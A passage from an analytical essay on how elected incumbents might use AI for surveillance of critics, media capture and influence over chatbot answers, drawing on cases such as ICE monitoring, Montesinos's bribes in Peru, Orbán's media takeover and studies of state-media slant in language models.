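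A government can often use a simpler method and order the platform to hand over the account holder's details. US prosecutors have issued at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to Bluesky, X, Meta and other platforms to identify pseudonymous critics of ICE, according to a lawsuit described in *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union filed the suit in November 2026 for four anonymous users, who allege retaliation for protected speech. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, says that ICE investigates credible threats to its employees and calls the claim that it is suppressing speech "categorically FALSE". Such subpoenas have had mixed success, according to Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

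A subpoena gives a more reliable answer than a model's guess, but the company that receives it may resist or warn the user, who can then sue. An AI agent that reads public posts doesn't leave the record that a subpoena does. AI therefore helps a government most where a legal order would fail or attract attention.

### Mapping who organises with whom

Mapping a movement starts with records of who calls whom, who reposts whom, who belongs to which group chat and whose phones were in the same place. Standard software has long been able to turn these records into a network and pick out people who have many connections or who link two groups. Language models can also read the messages, so they can distinguish two people planning a march from two people arguing about football, which a count of messages cannot do.

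Location data makes such maps more revealing, even when brokers sell it without names. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier research that found four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately any system identifies political organisers this way, perhaps because researchers have no reliable list of organisers to check the results against. Some errors are still predictable. A phone at three demonstrations may belong to an organiser, a reporter, a street vendor or a police officer. Experienced organisers may leave their phones at home, so the map is likely to miss some of the people a government most wants to find.

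### How ICE watches its critics

ICE's monitoring combines several of these tasks. In an undated tender, ICE asked for a contractor to monitor "all social media activities" in real time, connect each user's different accounts, write psychological profiles and analyse links between people who made threats. The contractor's regular reports were to count "negative references to ICE". ICE said it needed the monitoring because threats had grown and had led to physical attacks on its buildings and employees' homes. It barred the contractor from entering restricted sites or interacting with the people being monitored. The tender's list of sites includes Vine and StumbleUpon, which closed in the 2010s, so ICE probably reused an older text. If so, demand for this kind of monitoring predates today's language models.

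In September 2025 ICE gave the social media monitoring work to Amivero, a company in Virginia, for up to $8.19 million over three years, according to *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) in YAC News, a small outlet that cites federal contract data. On average, 15 full-time staff work on it. Truthout's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* reported that ICE has also signed a $5.7 million contract with Zignal Labs for AI-driven monitoring software. ICE also uses a search service called SocialNet, according to Kiowa County Press' *How ICE’s plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy*. No accuracy figures are public for any of these.

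ICE's surveillance may be narrower than what it asked for. Its August 2025 privacy assessment describes searches built on "threat-based keywords", and DHS denies conducting mass surveillance. But YAC News, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that contractors compile files on people they flag, including their workplaces, vehicle registrations and Social Security numbers where they can find them. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two ICE agents approached a New York content creator who had identified online the ICE agent who fatally shot a woman in Minneapolis. The content creator was working at a polling station when the two agents came with a written warning and a request to delete the post. DHS later alleged that the post had included the identified agent's home address, which the content creator denies.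 Prosecutors have reportedly not brought charges.

It is unclear whether ICE's monitoring counts as entrenchment. ICE is using state power and does not notify the people whose posts it collects, but it is disputed whether the monitoring serves one political side. Protecting officers from violence is a neutral purpose, and some of the threats are surely real. But it is harder to explain counting negative references to the agency as protection, since most criticism is not a threat. The ACLU's case may produce better evidence about how ICE chose its targets, but the court has not yet ruled.

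Ball describes a "near-future hypothetical" in which the FBI uses hundreds of AI-powered fake personas to join protesters' private chat groups, learn their plans and help the police prepare mass arrests. Ball argues that all the necessary technology exists. That may be correct, but the scenario is not evidence that any agency has done this.

### An illustrative example: searching a whole population

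The numbers in this example are invented. A country has 10 million adults, of whom 2,000 organise for the opposition. The government screens everyone's records with a system that flags 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in fifty of those flagged is an organiser.

The general formula for the share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is

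precision = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of organisers in the population, c is the share of organisers that the system catches and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. Here p is 0.0002, c is 0.95 and f is 0.01, which gives a precision of about 1.9%. When the people sought are this rare, false positives matter far more than misses. Catching every organiser would raise precision only to 2.0%, while halving the rate of false positives would nearly double it, to 3.7%.

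Officers now have to check 101,900 people. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 34,000 hours, or 19 officer-years at 1,800 hours a year. A rough price for this labour is the ceiling of ICE's contract with Amivero, which comes to about $182,000 per worker per year, including software and overheads. At that rate, the checks would cost about $3.4 million, or $34 per person checked.

Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each of their agent's investigations. At that price, a model could check everyone for between $100,000 and $410,000, which is 3% to 12% of what the officers would cost. A model that only read an existing file would probably cost less. If each check took as long as the identifications in Wen and Li's experiment, a hundred copies of the agent working in parallel would finish in half a day to three days.

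A government that could neither pay for 19 extra officers nor accept the delay could therefore still afford the check, though that doesn't mean it should trust the results.

### The argument that every threshold fails

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that errors put a lasting limit on this kind of surveillance. Any system that estimates risk needs a threshold above which it flags a person. A low threshold catches more of a government's opponents but also flags many innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high threshold misses real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that more data or better engineering will not remove it, because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour when they know the state is watching, and officials manipulate the numbers their superiors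 judge them by.

They expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening control around sensitive dates and loosening it after a backlash. Their main example is China, which suddenly abandoned its "zero covid" policy in late 2022 after nationwide protests. This shows that overreach can force even a powerful autocracy to retreat, but it is weaker evidence about AI. People were protesting against lockdowns that local officials enforced rigidly, and a better-calibrated prediction system would not obviously have prevented the protests.

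The core of the argument is sound. For any given system, moving the threshold trades one error for the other. But a government can also change the system, and a cheap second check does exactly that. Suppose a model re-examines the 101,900 people in the example. It keeps 90% of the organisers and, in the better case, clears 99% of the people flagged by mistake:

| Stage | People still flagged | Organisers among them | Organisers missed so far |
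|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 101,900 | 1,900 (2%) | 100 |
| After a good second check | 2,700 | 1,710 (63%) | 290 |
| After a weak second check, which clears only 80% of the mistakes | 21,700 | 1,710 (8%) | 290 |

The dilemma remains, because the second check wrongly drops another 190 organisers. But a good check gives the government a mostly correct list, and officers could review all 2,700 people in about half an officer-year. Lermen and colleagues measured a similar improvement in a real task, finding the Hacker News accounts of 987 people among 89,000 candidates. With the system set so that 99% of its answers were correct, a search by text similarity alone found 4.4% of the accounts. Adding a language model to reason about the most similar candidates raised this to 45.1%.

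Using a second model to check the first is a weak safeguard because the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. If both read the same messages, a journalist who spends all day talking to organisers will look like an organiser to both. A second check works best when it uses new evidence.

A person's identity is easier to verify than their political role. When a model matches an account to a person, the match is either right or wrong, and an officer can often confirm it. Whether someone is an organiser depends partly on how the term is defined, and whether they will become a threat may not be settled yet. Without correct answers to compare with, a government can't measure its error rates, so it may not know whether its second check is good or weak.

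Even for identities, the evidence is weak when matches are very rare. Lermen and colleagues report that when only one account in 10,000 has a match, their method still finds about 9% of identifiable users, and 90% of its answers are correct. By their formula, this requires the method to give a wrong name to at most about one in a million accounts without a match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, too few to confirm a rate that low. Even if the method made no mistakes on them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of its answers would be correct.

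How much false positives hurt a government also depends on what it does to the people it flags. Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that innocent people notice and resent what happens to them. That is true if the police visit or arrest them, and in a democracy those people can also sue and vote. If a flag only causes a model to reread someone's posts, that person will probably never know. An elected incumbent who wants to preserve deniability can therefore tolerate many false positives in the early stages of screening, as long as few of them lead to a police visit or an arrest.

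### When the rivals are already known

The threshold hardly matters when an incumbent wants to watch a few dozen rivals. The political targets in the spyware cases included a campaign chief, a party leader and well-known journalists, and no government needed a prediction system to find them. AI would have helped governments read what the spyware collected, and a mistake in a summary would have affected one item of intelligence about someone they already wanted to watch.

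Incumbents can also find unknown organisers more easily by searching among the contacts of known rivals. Suppose thirty opposition figures have a combined 3,000 contacts, 300 of whom are organisers. The system from the earlier example would flag 285 organisers and 27 other people, so 91% of its flags would be right even without a second check. In practice, its error rate would be higher in this group, because politicians' friends and colleagues resemble organisers more than the average citizen does. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the non-organisers, about half of its flags would still be right, compared with one in fifty across the whole population.

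The threshold problem therefore protects people with no close connection to a known opponent much better than it protects an opposition party's staff and volunteers. It also gives some protection to an anonymous critic or a civil servant who leaks, since the government has to search a large group for one person. For the thirty rivals themselves, the remaining obstacle is obtaining their messages for a model to summarise, which still takes a cooperative phone company or working spyware, and an official willing to approve it.

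## How incumbents bring the press under control

To keep voters from learning about its failures, an incumbent needs influence over the press. The main ways to get it are to bribe owners, to give state advertising to friendly outlets and withhold it from critical ones, and to help allies buy outlets. An incumbent can also use licences, lawsuits and other legal powers against owners who resist. When this works, the outlets still look independent but protect the incumbent, which is called media capture.

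### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Bribes rarely leave records, but in Peru they did. Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, closed congress in 1992, and then won elections in 1995 and 2000. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and media owners to keep him in power. Montesinos demanded signed receipts and filmed many of the payments, which gave him a threat to use against anyone who turned on him. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare what he paid between 1998 and 2000:

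| Recipients | Typical bribe per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 for Channel 2, $1.5 million for Channel 4 | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because no payment data survive for 26 of the judges involved.

In exchange for $500,000, Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and agreed to broadcast nothing about candidates or politics without his written approval. At least one tabloid charged by the item, at $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline. Montesinos also paid outlets through state advertising, and the government let them work off unpaid taxes by running free advertisements for its health agency.

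McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, since Montesinos paid so much more to control it than to control politicians or judges. But a price also depends on how easily the buyer can go elsewhere. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party was ten votes short of a majority, and Montesinos could choose from 69 opposition members. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of five judges. A politician or judge who asked for too much could lose the deal to a colleague. Montesinos needed every widely watched channel, so each owner could hold out for more, and the owners were also richer.

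The totals are more informative than the individual bribes. Montesinos paid about ten times as much to control television as to control congress, so he must have thought television was worth at least what he paid. Courts may still have mattered even though the total for judges was low, because bribes can be low when many judges are willing to take them. McMillan and Zoido stress that the checks on power depend on one another, and the case of Baruch Ivcher shows how.

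Ivcher was the majority owner of Channel 2, which in 1997 began to investigate torture inside the intelligence service and Montesinos's unexplained income. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a television channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders. Using force silenced the channel, but it harmed the government more than a quiet payment did, because it led to street protests in Lima and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives.

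Montesinos never bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, was financially sound and protective of its reputation. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another politician to change sides. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, the bribed channels eventually showed it too, and the government collapsed.

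### Why one free outlet can be enough

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models this problem mathematically. Suppose that *n* outlets all have proof of the same scandal. If one publishes it, every voter finds out and the incumbent loses. The outlets that publish share an audience worth *a* in sales and advertising, so an outlet that publishes alone earns all of *a*.

Now suppose that the incumbent tries to silence them all. Each outlet knows that if it refuses while the others accept, it will have the story to itself. It will therefore not settle for the *a*/*n* it would earn if everyone published, and the incumbent has to offer it the full *a*. Payment is also inefficient. Delivering one dollar of benefit to an owner costs the incumbent τ dollars, once legal risk, damage to reputation and wasted money are included. Capture pays if the total cost is lower than *r*,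 the value of staying in office:

n × τ × a < r

In this invented example, staying in office is worth $90 million and an exclusive story is worth $10 million:

| Situation | Outlets (n) | Cost of delivering $1 (τ) | Cost of silencing all | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | $2.00 | $80 million | Captured |
| A new outlet opens | 5 | $2.00 | $100 million | Free |
| The government finds a cheaper way to pay | 5 | $1.50 | $75 million | Captured |

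The new outlet would earn only $2 million from the story if all five outlets published it, but silencing that outlet costs the government $20 million. If the government finds a cheaper way to pay outlets, it spends less to silence each one.

How hard it is for a government to reward an outlet, τ, depends largely on who owns the outlet. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be the easiest to reward, unless they have strong protections, and private outlets with many shareholders to be the hardest. An owner with other businesses is also easy to reward, because a government that can't openly hand a publisher cash can award the publisher's construction company a road contract. A government can also offer exclusive interviews, although an interview is worth less to each outlet if many others get one too.

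Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state held at least 30% of the market among the largest newspapers, heads of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. This fits the model, but the causation could run the other way, since long-serving leaders have more time to take over newspapers.

The least realistic assumption is that one outlet can inform everyone. Montesinos dismissed *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people. For years he was right that outlets with small audiences did little harm. Channel N brought the government down because it had a videotape that viewers could judge for themselves and that larger channels could not ignore for long.

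### How Orbán's allies took over much of Hungary's press

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 1998 to 2002, returned to power in 2010. *The Art of Media War* (2022), by the Hungarian news site 444, describes how he first relied on Lajos Simicska, his former college roommate and a founder of their party, Fidesz. Simicska's business group owned the main right-wing daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, and several billboard companies, and in 2011 a close partner of his bought *Metropol*, a free tabloid.

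State advertising helped pay for this. In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2017) compared where state-owned companies, such as the national lottery, advertised with where private companies did. If both were only trying to reach customers, a newspaper's change of owner should not have mattered much to either. But in the month *Metropol* changed hands, its share of state companies' newspaper advertising jumped from 20% to 50%, while its share of private companies' advertising stayed low. After the 2010 election, Simicska's share of state companies' billboard advertising rose from 30% to more than 80%. Billboards carry no articles, so a wish to support conservative journalism does not easily explain that increase. Under left-wing governments, state companies had divided their advertising between the main left-wing and right-wing dailies roughly in line with the market.

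In February 2015 Simicska publicly broke with Orbán. His two papers' share of state companies' newspaper advertising had started falling a few months earlier, and it went from 60% to 20%. *Magyar Nemzet* then began to report more on government corruption, and within about a year and a half it was covering the subject nearly as much as the main left-wing daily.

The opposite change followed at Origo, one of Hungary's two leading news sites. In 2014 its owner, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, replaced the editor, allegedly under government pressure. In 2016 a business group with ties to the central bank governor's cousin bought the site. Of the advertising that state companies placed on the two sites, Origo's share rose by 49 to 61 percentage points relative to its share of private companies' advertising, compared with the period before either change. The share of its articles that covered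 corruption scandals fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to its main rival, Index.

The Origo case is stronger evidence than the quarrel, because an angry Simicska might have ordered critical coverage even if his advertising had not changed. Owners may also favour the government because they agree with it. Szeidl and Szucs estimate in the published version, *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), that both ideology and the exchange of favours shaped coverage. They add that state advertising makes owning an outlet more profitable for investors who already support the government, so it influences who buys outlets as well as what those outlets publish.

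*Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) examined the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. In months when government advertising in a paper was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), the paper gave corruption scandals about a quarter of a front page less coverage. This is only a correlation, but the data covers presidents from different parties.

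The 2017 version of the Hungarian study also estimates τ. It cost the government about $1.90 to deliver a dollar of advertising benefit to a friendly owner, because the advertisements often ran where they were less useful to the state companies. At that rate, taxpayers covered most of the cost of capture.

After the break with Simicska, Orbán's allies bought or started outlets separately. A government commissioner bought TV2, one of the two main commercial television channels, and a former *Magyar Nemzet* editor started a new pro-government daily. Szeidl and Szucs found no direct business ties between the owners they examined and compare this split ownership to divide and rule. It left no single owner with as much power as Simicska had held.

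The purchases then spread to the regions. The main left-wing daily, *Népszabadság*, which had been printing about 37,000 copies, closed in 2016, and about three weeks later a company under the influence of Orbán's friend Lőrinc Mészáros bought the title, according to a London School of Economics blog post. Another publisher, Russmedia, sold three regional dailies with a combined circulation of more than 105,000. Regional papers were read in the areas where Fidesz won many of its votes.

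In 2018 the owners of nearly 500 pro-government outlets simultaneously donated them to a single foundation run by Orbán loyalists, according to ABC News' *How Hungary's Orbán uses control of the media to escape scrutiny*. In 2020 almost all of Index's staff resigned after its editor lost his job under political pressure. ABC News also cites the watchdog Mérték's finding that pro-Fidesz outlets received up to 90% of state advertising revenue.

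The takeover was never complete. Klubrádió, a critical radio station, moved to internet streaming, and other independent journalists started new websites, including Telex and Direkt36 (Pressing Issues, *How Hungary's Independent Media Helped Defeat Orbán*). Shortly before Fidesz lost the 2026 election, Tóth (2026) argued in *Bad news for Orbán* that these outlets' reporting on corruption had helped the opposition grow. That is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and does not measure the effect.

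### Effects on votes

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, about three-quarters of the population could receive NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared areas with and without its signal. They estimated that access to NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and increased the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. The effect would probably be smaller for an established party, because the government party was only a few months old and voters had little loyalty to it.

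In Venezuela, closing an opposition channel backfired. In May 2007 the left-wing government of Hugo Chávez refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a popular opposition channel, and a pro-government channel replaced it overnight. Some areas could still receive Globovisión, another opposition channel, while others lost opposition television altogether. In *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, Knight and Tribin (2022) used ratings data to show that fewer people watched the replacement and that more watched Globovisión where it was available. They also found that support for Chávez then fell in areas with a Globovisión signal relative to those without one.

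The Besley–Prat model would predict this, since the last free outlet gains the audience of those the government silences. But the comparison is between areas, so it does not show whether Chávez lost support nationally. The closure may have helped him where Globovisión did not reach. Viewers could also still turn to other media. Human Rights Watch found in 2008 that the government had discriminated against critical outlets and encouraged self-censorship, but that public debate remained vibrant.

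*Print It Yourself!* (Drucker and Gáspár, 2025) studies a campaign in Hungary in which activists delivered a newsletter of independent news door to door before the 2022 election. The activists did not choose places at random, so the researchers used three methods to isolate the newsletter's effect. One compared homes on and off the activists' routes within the same town, and another relied on changes in the weather. All three pointed to small increases in turnout and in the opposition's share of the vote. The governing party, Fidesz, did not lose support, so the newsletter seems to have persuaded people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. A shortage of independent news had probably kept some of them from voting, but the newsletter did little to change the minds of government supporters.

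Captured media can also change what people believe. IPI's *How media capture left Hungarian voters vulnerable to disinformation* cites a survey of 1,000 voters in the last days of the same campaign. It found that 30% of opposition voters believed the false claim that their own candidate for prime minister would take Hungary to war. The survey did not establish where they had heard the claim or how many changed their vote.

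### What AI changes

AI makes it much cheaper to produce articles for a captured outlet. An owner with twenty local news sites needs very few journalists if a language model can rewrite one approved article in twenty ways, adding local names and details. Owners already influence what their sites publish. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) compared coverage across thousands of news sites in ten Western countries, scoring its similarity from 0 to 1. When two sites came to share an immediate owner, their score was 0.33 higher than when they had separate owners. The tone of their reporting also became more similar, and this effect was about twice as large for political events as for other events. Matter and Widmer suggest that the low cost of reusing articles online may have strengthened owners' influence. Language models lower that cost further and can make the copying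 harder to notice.

AI also reduces the staff needed to check that owners keep their side of a bargain. Montesinos boasted of having staff who monitored the channels: "24 hours they are transcribing for me." He wanted to know how much airtime each topic got, and how much of it was for or against the government. Speech recognition and a language model could now produce the same report for every station in a country, including small ones that were not worth an employee's time.

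New independent outlets also benefit from cheaper content. In one version of Besley and Prat's model, outlets enter the market until the expected income no longer covers the cost of starting up. In the earlier example, suppose each outlet has a 50% chance of getting the scandal, so that an exclusive is worth $5 million on average. If starting an outlet costs $1.25 million, four will enter, and the incumbent can afford to silence them for $80 million. If AI reduces the startup cost to $1 million, a fifth will enter, and silencing all five will cost more than staying in office is worth to the incumbent.

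Another news outlet makes it more expensive for an incumbent to buy the press's silence only if that outlet can uncover a scandal and reach voters with it. A site that rewrites other people's news has nothing of its own to suppress, so the incumbent doesn't need to pay it. Investigative reporting still requires sources who trust a journalist, documents that someone is willing to leak, and money for lawyers. AI can speed up the search through leaked files, but a government can sue the publisher or refuse it a licence.

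Reducing the cost of writing articles also doesn't directly lower the price of buying off an outlet's owner. In the model, that price depends on what the outlet could earn by publishing and how hard it is to pay the owner, neither of which depends on the cost of writing an article. The price could fall indirectly if people get their news from AI systems instead of news sites, because an outlet with fewer readers earns less from a scoop.

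Established outlets are also valuable because they already have an audience. In October 2025, months before an election, Indamedia, a company half-owned by a pro-government businessman, bought *Blikk*, Hungary's main tabloid (Reuters, *Pro-Orban media group buys Hungary's main tabloid ahead of 2026 election*, 2025). The deal may have had commercial reasons, but Indamedia did not need to buy a newspaper just to get articles, because language models could already write a tabloid's articles for very little.

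Even a well-funded government has trouble buying attention this way online. Transitions' *Diminishing returns on media capture* argues that Fidesz saw early that audiences were moving to social media platforms too large to take over as it had newspapers, and built a second communications network for them. Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, found that in the 2026 campaign Fidesz published two to three times as much as its main rival on some platforms but got less engagement.

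## Chatbots as a news source that governments can influence

Many voters now ask chatbots about politics. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally, and 39% said they had used it to understand politics, even if only rarely. In the week before the 2024 British election, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information.

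Far fewer people depend on chatbots for news. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a May 2026 Gallup poll in which only 7% of US adults relied on AI for news "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and 57% did not use it for news at all. The two polls are compatible if most of the 46% use AI for news only occasionally. Internationally, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

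Chatbots may have more influence when people use them to check other news. A third of the people who use them for news ask them whether a source is reliable, and the Reuters Institute found that this use ranks especially high in countries including Turkey and Hungary. Many users also see only the chatbot's version. Across 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they often or always clicked through to the original article. If voters in a country with a captured press use chatbots to check what they read, an incumbent has a reason to influence the answers.

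An incumbent could try to influence the news people get from chatbots by filling the training data with friendly articles, setting political conditions when the government buys AI, or pressing a company to change its chatbot.

### State-controlled media in the training data

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the open web. If pro-government outlets write most of the available text about politics in a language, a model may repeat their view without anyone at the AI company intending it. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in six studies, five of them about China (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026).

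Researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had either scripted for newspapers or selected for an official app. In CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models, they found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with those articles. That is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on which leader or institution was named.

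The training data of commercial models is secret, so the researchers tested those models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. The models completed common phrases from the Chinese web no more often, so their training data probably included state media.

To measure the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model, extra training on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled outlets and ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect, so the general tone of writing in Chinese did not fully explain the scripts' effect. They also asked a commercial model, GPT-3.5, the same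 political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

The sixth study is the most relevant to elected governments. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, including Hungary, Poland, Greece, Serbia, Turkey and India. Commercial models answered questions about each country in the local language and in English. The less free the country's press, the more often the local-language answer was the more favourable one. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government slant, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.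 This means the pattern is very regular across countries, but it doesn't show how large the slant is in any one of them.

Outside China, the link to captured media is only a correlation, because the researchers did not trace articles from outlets in countries such as Hungary into any model. The correlation may also arise because people who write in the local language think better of their government than foreigners who write about it in English. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

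An incumbent who wanted to use this method deliberately would need the cooperation of news outlets but not of any AI company. Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same wording, and uses a language rare in the training data and concentrated in one country. The nearly 500 outlets that Orbán's allies put into one foundation seem to fit that description. State-funded media also tend to leave their articles free to read, while many independent publishers restrict access, so companies that collect text from the web may pick up more of the government's version.

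The method would reach anyone who asks a chatbot a question in the local language but would have much less effect on answers in English. A user can't see which articles shaped an answer, although researchers can detect a slant by comparing answers across languages. The method is slow because an article affects only models trained after its publication, so it couldn't be used to hide a scandal that breaks a week before an election. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which would let a captured outlet influence them sooner, but an independent outlet's reporting could reach them in the same way.

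AI developers can also filter the data they collect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data, partly by using a list of websites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. Such a list would not have been enough in the Chinese case, where only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. To find the rest, a developer would have to recognise the text itself.

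### Conditions on the models a government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke" AI, critics' term for AI with progressive views on race and gender. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model gives accurate answers and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

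The administration's main reason for the order was that ideological bias makes AI unreliable. One of its examples was an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The complaint had some basis, since Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users published historically inaccurate ones. A government also has an ordinary interest in buying accurate tools, and the order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold to private customers. But the only "dogma" the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion. Trump also described a wider aim when he signed it, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

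The White House budget director, Russell Vought, issued the detailed rules that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the two principles to their purchasing policies. Sellers must provide at least a usage policy, a technical summary, user guides and a way to report biased answers. For some uses, agencies may also ask for the results of political bias tests and for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. The rules exempt national security systems and expire after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

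Some critics say the standard is too vague to be safe. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations examined draft contract terms from the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. The draft would let the government test models against its own benchmarks without defining "objectivity" or "historical accuracy". EPIC warns that an administration could use this to make developers change their models to suit its politics. CGP (2026), which represents government contractors, objects that most contractors build on other companies' models and cannot guarantee neutrality. The two principles may also conflict, since Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful produced a left-leaning bias. The law professor Genevieve Lakier told *The New York Times* (republished in *The Spokesman-Review*) that the order seemed to be "an unconstitutional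 act of jawboning", meaning official pressure on private speech.

Others think enforcement is too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that companies grade their own models and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Agencies also kept using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after a coalition that included Hickok's organisation complained that it had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial. A vague rule that officials enforce only when they choose would allow an incumbent to punish one company's slant and overlook another's. The Grok case is consistent with such selective enforcement but does not prove it, because the government may be slow to act against any supplier.

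Setting no conditions would also carry a risk. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that when a government buys a frontier model, it transfers some decisions about values from elected officials to the developer. Elected officials therefore have a legitimate reason to care about a model's politics.

This method needs the cooperation of AI companies, which have money at stake. It directly affects public employees. According to Hickok, more than 3 million people use a Pentagon platform that includes Grok. The public would notice a difference only if companies changed their ordinary chatbots too. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicts that they will, but acknowledges that companies might change only how they describe their models. None of these critics names a company that has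 altered its public chatbot's political answers to comply. Outsiders can see the pressure more easily than the response, because the rules are public but companies send their documents to the agencies.

### Pressure to change the answers

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes by rewriting its system prompt. This requires only a few employees, and the change can reach every user at once. About half of US adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them every day (Pew Research Center, 2026). xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software steered it towards a particular political topic, as Waight and colleagues note. The incident confirms that a developer can redirect a chatbot, but it does not show that a government requested the change.

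The best-documented official threat came from Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general. In July 2025 he threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a deceptive business practices claim because their chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. He also demanded internal documents about how the companies suppress or alter information. The pressure came from a state official rather than the federal government, but it was on behalf of the sitting president.

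The companies had a strong legal defence. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *NRA v. Vullo*, that officials may not use regulatory threats to punish or suppress speech indirectly. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that the rule may not matter if companies would rather appease politicians than fight them. Platformer's report does not show that any of the four companies changed its answers.

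Republicans have accused Democrats of the same thing. In March 2025, Rep. Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. The subpoenas do not establish that it did. A year later, the Trump administration asked Congress to stop federal officials from coercing AI companies for partisan reasons, according to Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*.

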